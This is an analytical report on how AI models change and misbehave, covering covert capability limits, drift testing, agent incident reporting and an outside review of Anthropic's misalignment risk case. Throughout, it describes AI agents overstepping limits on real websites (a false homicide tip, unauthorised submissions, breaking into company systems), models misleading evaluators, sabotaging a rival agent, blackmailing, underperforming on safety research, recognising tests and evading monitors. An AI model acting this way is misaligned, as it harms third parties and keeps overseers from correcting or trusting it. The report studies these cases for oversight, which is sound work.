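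In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Claude model with filters for several kinds of risky request. Most of the filters openly switched the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But when a request seemed to concern building a frontier language model, Fable 5 was designed to give worse answers without telling the user. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and making small adjustments to the model itself. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's original description of this behavior, which Anthropic has since removed.

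Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have been affected. The share would have been smaller if they were heavy users.

Critics learned of the policy from one paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a backlash began within hours of the release. Anthropic apologised the next day, and the 11 June entry in the change log of its *System Card* (2026) states that flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model. Without that paragraph, researchers comparing Fable 5 with its rivals on the affected tasks would have mistaken the safeguard's effect for the model's ability.

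Suspicion has continued since the policy ended. In late November, Anthropic denied that it trains Claude to sabotage users' work and attributed some of the new complaints to overcaution (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). A user cannot tell from a single bad answer whether the cause is a hidden safeguard, an overcautious model or an ordinary mistake.

OpenAI's safety checks also moved some users of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to another model before the company had a way to tell everyone affected. OpenAI wrote on its *Cyber Safety* page that only an early test version of one program displayed a message when this happened, and that the other programs would do so within days.

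### The prime-number test of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt to measure such changes from outside but now mainly of historical interest, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. In one test, the models had to reason step by step and say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

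Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become stupider. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the first version of the study had used only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "composite" gets zero, even though neither checks the numbers. They argued that GPT-4 had changed its usual guess rather than lost an ability.

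Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes, which produced the figures above. The new results support the objection for the June model. It called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so it got nearly all the composites right and nearly all the primes wrong. The March model had done more than guess. The researchers read eight of its worked answers and found that the logic was mostly sound and seven reached the right conclusion. The June model had largely stopped following the instruction to work step by step, so the test couldn't measure whether it could still have worked out the answers.

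The difference between a model's habits and its abilities matters a great deal to anyone asking whether AI is getting better or worse, but less to a company whose software relies on a particular prompt. If the model stops following that prompt, the software breaks, and the company has to notice and write a new prompt.

### How many prompts it takes to notice

Users' impressions prompted most of these investigations, but they are weak evidence on their own. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* describes an online poll in which more than 60% of over 1,200 voters said that Google's Gemini had got worse. The voters had chosen to take part, and the poll did not measure Gemini's performance. Gemini can also select a model automatically based on the difficulty of a request, so voters may have been judging different models.

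A user can do better with a fixed set of prompts that have known answers, run at regular intervals and scored the same way each time. The set has to be large, because scores vary by chance. Suppose the service gets a share *p*₁ of prompts right before a change and *p*₂ after it. The number of prompts needed in each run is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

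The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its power). The expression in square brackets measures how much the two scores vary by chance. For a fall from 95% to 90%, it is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, so *n* = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

| Fall in the share of correct answers | Prompts needed in each run |
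|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,060 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,150 |

A drop in accuracy from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors, but a user who tries twenty prompts after each update will usually miss it. Giving both versions the same prompts helps because the user can compare their answers one by one. If 7% of all prompts pass on the old version and fail on the new one, and 2% do the reverse, about 280 prompts are enough to detect the drop.

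A user who tests every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the vendor changes nothing. The user can rerun the test after each alarm or require stronger evidence from the start. Limiting false alarms to one comparison in a thousand raises the number of prompts needed from 430 to about 940.

Checking whether code runs takes little effort, but a law firm whose lawyers spend ten minutes on each answer would need about 70 hours to mark 430 answers, so it could hardly do this every month. The firm should keep its prompts private, because if they end up in a model's training data, higher scores on those prompts could hide a decline.

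Even a good test set would have missed the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded 50% of the time instead of 95%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would have fallen by about a third of a percentage point, which takes about 60,000 prompts per run to detect. A user who happened to test during the worst hour would have needed about 230.

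### Testing whether it is still the same model

A user can also ask whether the answers still come from the same source, without judging whether they are right. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford published a method they call model equality testing. The user collects several answers to each prompt at one time, which serve as the reference, and several more later. A formula scores how similar any two answers are, for instance by how many characters match. If *R* stands for reference answers and *N* for new ones, the test calculates

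average similarity within *R* + average similarity within *N* − 2 × average similarity between *R* and *N*.

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the difference between them should be close to zero. To judge whether it is suspiciously large, the user shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the difference. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces a difference as large as the original.

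With about ten answers per prompt, the researchers' best test had a median power of 77% against a range of alterations, such as storing the weights less precisely to save money. They then tested 31 services that sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original weights.

A newer, much cheaper method tracks the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word, so it works only with vendors that report them. In 2025, Timothée Chauvin and colleagues showed that tracking these probabilities for a single word of output can reveal a change as small as one step of further training.

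Because the weights of models such as GPT and Claude are secret, users have to compare current outputs with a sample they collected earlier. The test will miss any change made before that sample was collected. A positive result also doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. When Anthropic repaired its word-selection software in September 2025, it warned that the correct version might also behave slightly differently, so the repair itself could have produced a positive result. These tests are best used to decide when to run the more expensive test with scored answers.

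### Fixed versions and notices

Many vendors let business customers keep using one version of a model, which is called version pinning. Customers do this through the API, the interface their own software uses to send requests to the model, by asking for a version with a date in its name. The results of earlier tests should then still apply. People who use the ChatGPT app cannot pin a version, and pinning does not prevent every kind of change.

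| What changes | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, until the vendor retires the version |
| Hidden instructions | Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | Yes, if the customer uses the API and writes the instructions |
| Default settings | Claude Code's reasoning effort, March 2026 | Yes, if the customer chooses the setting explicitly |
| Safety filters | Fable 5, June 2026 | No |
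| Serving hardware and software | Claude, August and September 2025 | No |

Customers who reached Claude through the API therefore escaped the faults of spring 2026 but not those of 2025.

Users also lose a pinned model when the vendor retires it to free computers for newer ones. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice, which is enough time to run a few hundred prompts on the replacement but may be too short for a hospital that needs a silent trial lasting months. Access sometimes ends without notice. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

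Vendors can give notice of changes with little effort, and users then know when to test again. But vendors can only give notice of changes they know about, and Anthropic did not know about its faults in August 2025. Notices can also be too vague to act on. On 27 October 2026, the first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) mentioned a potential issue with three services but not whether answers were slow or wrong, which a company relying on those services to act unsupervised would have needed to know.

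Slowing updates down also has drawbacks. A customer who had pinned the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would have missed its later improvement at identifying prime numbers. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it controls the version everyone uses. If each customer had needed to approve the change first, some people would have kept getting the harmful version for weeks. Vendors also need to close security holes quickly, and describing a hole before closing it would help attackers.

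Vendors can avoid much of this conflict by treating planned changes and urgent repairs differently. They can announce a new personality or default setting and keep the old version running long enough for customers to test both. For an urgent repair, they can act first and explain within days. OpenAI's April update was planned and not urgent.

### Changes to systems that regulators have approved

Medical device regulators have dealt with this problem for longer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a manufacturer to get a new review before making a significant change to a device. For AI that improves with new data, this would mean a review for every major retraining. A December 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan lists the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, the results it must achieve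 and the risks it may bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

A plan for a sepsis alarm might allow retraining on each hospital's own patients, provided that the new version detects at least as many cases as the old one on a fixed set of records and raises no more false alarms. The vendor has to commit to the test before it sees the result. The companies behind the chatbot updates did not have to do this. Such a plan suits a device with one task and a measurable outcome, but it would be much harder to write for a general chatbot, because the vendor cannot list in advance everything that might get worse. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for flattery, and a plan written by the same people would probably have left it out too.

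The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once its rules for these systems take effect, a vendor will have to assess a system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the vendor planned and documented in the first assessment do not count, even if the system keeps learning in use.

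A model update could therefore halve a system's accuracy on one employer's applications without counting as a substantial modification, if the system still met the Act's requirements overall. For most high-risk uses, the vendor also does the assessment itself, so it will usually be the first to judge whether its update was substantial. An employer that wants to know whether the system still works on its applicants will have to keep a set of past applications and rerun them after an update.

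## Claude's unintended actions on real websites: incident reporting for AI agents

An employer that reruns old job applications after an update can see whether the system's answers have changed. If the system is an agent with web access, the employer also needs to know what it does while producing an answer, such as whether it submits a form on somebody else's website. Transcripts, the step-by-step logs of an agent's work, record such actions. Vendors hold the transcripts of their own tests, so outsiders learn about failures in those tests mainly from incident reports that vendors publish or send to a regulator.

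Anthropic's incident report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites during tests and while Anthropic staff were using it.

### From a police tip line to a public report

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, submitted forms it should not have submitted, and obtained public data without paying the required fee. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form several times after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents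 sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, and that the department considered none of them.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

The police tip had a different cause. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive,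 but they didn't prohibit submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip at 11:27 pm |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face |
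| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip and stops the testing process that produced it |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police (its own report gives 8 October) |
| 9 October | The police publish a statement, and Anthropic publishes its report |

The police did not know that an AI had sent them a tip, because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The full delay was 81 days, and Anthropic did not notice the tip for 72 of those days.

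For most of that time, Anthropic had been searching its records for other problems. Its July search covered cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of August, describes a wider search for cases in which an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (a test environment isolated from outside systems) or the sandbox was badly set up. Neither search was likely to find a released model filling in a form on a public page that it was allowed to visit.

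Anthropic judged that these actions had done very little harm and said it knew of no case that touched customer data. It considered them much less serious than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it had reported in July and September. That seems right about the harm done, but it is less informative about the risk. A spam filter stopped the false murder tip, and officials did not explain why it had gone to spam, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A department with a different filter might have sent detectives to look for a nonexistent witness.

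After the discovery, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The earlier cutoff had covered only cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. Anthropic also stopped running some public tests, moved others offline, restricted its web tools, and began to fix or remove training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. It has built software to detect and block the behaviours, and in Anthropic's tests the software stopped every reported case. That is a weak test because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the software. A better test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the builders had not seen.

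### What a user learns, and what is missing

A user deciding whether to let an agent work alone can learn from the report which failures to guard against. A list of forbidden actions will probably leave something out, as Anthropic's did, so it's safer to list the allowed sites and actions and have software block the rest. Users can also test whether the agent stops when it cannot complete a task without breaking a rule, by giving it 60 such tasks on a website they own. If it stops every time, the rule of three puts the chance that it breaks a rule on such a task below about 5%.

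In the earlier cybersecurity incidents, the test instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Users therefore can't count on an agent to notice that its instructions are mistaken.

Users can't estimate from the report how often this happens, because Anthropic gave examples but not the number of runs they came from or a full account of how it searched. Its earlier reports gave more detail. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in July and found three incidents, or about 1 in 47,000.

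Even that rate is hard to use, because a model could only break into a real company if somebody had left its test connected to the internet. If 1% of the tests were connected, the rate among them was about 1 in 470. This second rate would be more relevant to customers, whose agents normally have internet access, but outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing how many tests were connected.

In September, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The result also depends on how many real cases the scan missed, and reading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would not settle that number. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no cases, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 1 in 1,000, or 472,000 missed cases.

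Anthropic could estimate how many cases its scan misses by planting known cases among the transcripts. If it planted 200 and the scan flagged 160, the scan would be catching about 80% of such cases, and the true number would probably be about 25% higher than the number found. This works only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought to plant. METR, which has examined some of Anthropic's evidence from the inside, came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

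Anthropic also left out the names of most of the organisations, in many cases at their request. This protects websites that may still have the same flaws, but prevents journalists from asking those organisations for their side. The Philadelphia police did give their side, including criticism of the delay that a vendor would not have volunteered. Anthropic says it will disclose more cases as it scans more transcripts, so it does not present the October list as complete.

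Users also have to judge whether similar incidents could happen with the product on sale. Some of the incidents involved unreleased models, and in the cybersecurity tests Anthropic had switched off the monitoring and filters that it adds to released models. Customers' agents may therefore behave better. But the false tip came from a model that customers could already use, and Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

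### Why the open vendor looks worse

In May 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the firm Irregular, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies. Google found out in July and told the companies and federal authorities. It didn't tell the public until September, when The Wall Street Journal asked. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse.

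Google's reasons were that the model had stopped each time and done no damage, and that it had mistaken real companies for test targets, which Google did not regard as misalignment (Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026)). Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had "acted appropriately". Stopping does count in Gemini's favour, but a company about to give an agent web access would still want to know that it had entered the wrong firm's systems three times. Whether this counts as misalignment matters much less to the customer, and a vendor that publishes only what it considers misalignment can leave out incidents that customers would want to know about.

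Suppose two vendors each run a million tests. The first vendor's agents take 10 harmful actions, and the vendor finds and publishes 8. The second vendor's agents take 50, and the vendor finds 10 but publishes only 1. The published counts make the second vendor's agents look eight times safer, even though they took five times as many harmful actions.

A vendor that has not searched its transcripts can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents, so buyers can't assume that a silent vendor is hiding something. In the unraveling argument, buyers assume the worst of any seller who doesn't disclose. The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this argument breaks down when the seller may not have the information.

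Buyers can be badly wrong if they treat a vendor's silence about incidents as a clean record. Suppose half of all vendors have had a serious incident, those vendors find it 60% of the time, and they publish half of what they find. Then 70% of the vendors with an incident are silent, as are all the vendors without one. The chance that a silent vendor has had an incident is 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or 41%, down from 50% before the buyer knew it was silent.

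Disclosing incidents can have other drawbacks for vendors. A nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI calls the suit meritless. In October, the FTC sent subpoenas about security incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, the vendors that had disclosed a series of them, though the disclosures may not have prompted the subpoenas. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI kept its July report on a misbehaving internal model off its official social media account because it worried that posting it would look like boasting about how powerful its models were.

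A vendor that never searches its transcripts for incidents has nothing to report and can't be accused of having known about them. But searching lets the vendor fix what it finds, and an incident can become public without its consent, through an outside tester with several clients or a company that finds an intruder in its logs. AFP's *Google's Gemini AI carried out cyberattacks, guessed passwords* (2026) reports similar episodes at Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI and Meta.

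Vendors' reports, where they exist, are also hard to compare. OpenAI published six in September under a new scheme for investigating misaligned models. In one, a model wrote instructions meant to hide its mistakes from the user, and in another, a model used an access key without permission and invented missing data. Refresher's *ChatGPT skrývá vlastní chyby. Společnost OpenAI o problému nyní promluvila* includes OpenAI's caveat that these cases do not prove such behaviour is common. Neither OpenAI's six reports nor Anthropic's October examples include the number of runs, and the two companies sorted their cases differently, so a buyer cannot use them to choose between ChatGPT and Claude.

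### Where incident reports go

Laws could fix the incentive by requiring every vendor to report the same things, but existing laws mostly cover much more serious incidents than a false tip.

| Channel | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, only anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
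| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Only the office's yearly reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulators | Not normally |
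| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and national regulators | Not normally |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone submits a case, and editors decide whether to include it | None | Everyone | Yes |
| OECD monitor | News coverage | None | Everyone | Yes |

The EU's 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the duty to report incidents involving those systems covers little. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a reporting duty since August 2025, and the amendment did not change that date.

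The police tip, like most of the other October cases, would probably not have triggered any of these duties, because it injured nobody, damaged nothing and deceived the police, not Anthropic. Even if the tip had counted, a legal deadline would have done little to shorten the delay. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, which is within California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. The other 72 days of the delay passed before Anthropic found the tip, when no deadline applied, so a vendor that does not search for incidents can comply with the deadline indefinitely.

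Confidentiality makes vendors more likely to be frank in these reports, because officials cannot pass them to competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers. But a hospital or law firm choosing an agent cannot read the reports, and can only hope that officials would act on an alarming one.

On 9 October, the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. This is closer to what the Philadelphia police wanted, but notifying the victim doesn't inform other customers unless the victim goes public, as the police did.

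Public databases collect AI incidents that become publicly known. Volunteers and editors build the AI Incident Database largely from press reports, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, generates its incident monitor automatically from the news. The monitor's quality varies. Its entry *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a model that worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. Software wrote the summary, and the OECD's explanation for listing the case calls it a misuse of the system, although the model had acted on its own initiative. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

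These databases are useful for finding out what can go wrong with a type of system, but they are a poor way to compare vendors because they include a case only after somebody has noticed it and a journalist has written about it. In August 2026, a search for AI models that had broken into real companies during tests would have returned cases from OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google's, which was already three months old. The Philadelphia tip would never have appeared if Anthropic had not found it and told the police.

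### What medical devices show about mandatory reports

The United States has required incident reports for medical devices for decades. Manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

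Many of those reports contain too little information to be useful. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 (25%), and that another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. AI might therefore have played a part in anywhere from 25% to 60% of the cases, depending on what happened in the unclear ones.

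The reports are also very unevenly spread. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 reports filed from 2010 to 2023 for more than 800 AI devices, and a handful of devices accounted for nearly all of them. It is hard to believe that the others almost never failed. Some may have had few users, but this can't be checked in MAUDE, which, like the federal crash reports on Tesla's cars, doesn't include how much each product was used.

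An AI error is also easy to miss. If an infusion pump stops, a nurse sees it and somebody files a report. When software fails to flag a tumour or sepsis, the patient looks like any other patient whose illness doctors caught late. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's reporting system, designed for devices that break, is poorly suited to a model whose accuracy drops because the patient population has changed.

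*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 266 reported safety events involving devices that use machine learning. Only 7% came from how people used the device. The rest came from the device itself, most often from the data that went into it. But the problems of use were about four times as likely to harm someone, and a reporting form that covers only what the product did wrong would miss much of what matters about them. The same is true for agents, because their instructions are often part of the failure, as they were in Philadelphia.

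Companies that run agents can keep a better record than any of these databases, because they have the transcripts and know how many tasks were run. Software can list each form an agent submitted, each purchase it made and each outside site it contacted, so a person only needs to check whatever falls outside an approved list. If an agent has done 5,000 tasks and the check finds four unauthorised actions, the rate is probably below 1 in 500. The company can then ask the vendor what rate it found in its own tests.

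## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review: outside evaluators inside a vendor

A company can count the unauthorised actions its own agents have taken, but not those a model would take in situations that have not come up yet. Some of those actions could be much worse than a false tip to the police. Researchers call the underlying problem misalignment, where a model acts on aims or habits its developer did not intend. Vendors assess this risk themselves, and since October 2025 the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments.

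### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Anthropic raised the rating because of what models did in tests meant to bring out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get around the limits of test environments, and shut down a rival agent when several agents competed in one workspace.

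The rating covers only catastrophes, so a user can't infer from it how often an agent will pay the wrong invoice or submit a form it shouldn't.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm in secret and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It considers severe misalignment that it doesn't know about very unlikely if it would affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and expects it to do little harm if it appears only in certain contexts. It says that safeguards, such as software that reviews records of what models do inside the company, would probably stop most of the remaining harm. It also claims that it has considered the right threats and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

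Anthropic bases its claim about unknown, pervasive misalignment on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the details of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of how they behave. It judges that two of these make such misalignment "somewhat unlikely", the other two make it "unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

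That step works only if the four kinds of evidence are largely independent. If each one cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, four independent ones would cut the odds to 1/81 of their starting value. But Anthropic presumably learned how earlier models behave partly from the same sort of tests it gives the current ones. If those two kinds of evidence count as one, the odds fall only to 1/27.

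### METR agrees with the conclusion but not the argument

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this case for METR in October. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its raw evidence.

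The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

The reason matters because a catastrophe happens only if several things go wrong together. To use made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is 1 in 2,000. If the next model has a 30% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two probabilities stay the same, the risk is 1.5%, or thirty times higher. A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities therefore gets weaker as models become more capable.

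The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples that the company withheld from the public version. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be good reasons to withhold them, since a description of how a model got past a monitor could help someone do it again. But anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to notice.

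METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. In February Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey on their use inside the company. METR (2026) found in May that the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

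In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Summarizing all of these reviews as "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be accurate but would leave out the details a careful reader most needs.

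### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic lists as a limitation in its report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may come from an implausible scenario or a suspiciously neat set of files. The model may then behave better than it would in real use. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March 2026, and its main disagreement was also about evaluation awareness.

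Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising an artificial situation about 13% of the time in automated tests in autumn 2025, according to LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*. In one conversation it told the evaluators that it thought they were testing it. Newer models seem to show such signs more often. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without mentioning it. Published rates count only visible signs, so the true rates could be higher.

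How much this weakens a test depends on which scenarios the model recognises. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises any given scenario 90% of the time, at random, it will misbehave in 1% of them. Its chance of getting through 500 scenarios without misbehaving is about 1 in 150, so a large set of tests would almost certainly expose it. If it instead recognises every scenario written in a certain style, and all 500 share that style, it will pass them all, just as a harmless model would. The recognition rate alone, whether 13% or 90%, doesn't show which of these situations applies.

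A particular test may also have been in a model's training data, as the answers to public benchmarks are. Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of a well-known fictional scenario. Several later Claude models never did, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the result.

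Tests of capability have the same weakness, which matters because METR's agreement depended on capability. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as capabilities work or as safety research. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description. In most of the original sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the sessions. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. Even so, anyone who tested the model only on the safety version would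 have underestimated its ability by more than a third.

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, but this can be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard, and Anthropic has restricted it in its own evaluations. Both decisions protect the public, but they probably also make the tests easier to recognise.

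Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations in November. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Small design choices can change the results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and in what order the options appear. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. It also recommends checking AI graders against human experts and testing with long conversations, because people usually extract harmful information gradually.

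A vendor that followed all of this advice would have much better tests of how its model responds to people. The advice would help less with misalignment, because a model may respond differently when nobody is testing it.

### Can any test of behaviour be enough?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that this difficulty is fundamental. They use "behavioural assurance" to mean evidence from a model's outputs, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. They accept that such evidence can show that a model has a capability, or that its bias stays within certain bounds. But they argue that it cannot show a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

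They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from what was tested to what is claimed. A fragile claim can still be true. Anthropic's "very unlikely" claim is fragile for both reasons, because outsiders can't rerun its assessment and the assessment consists partly of tests a model might recognise.

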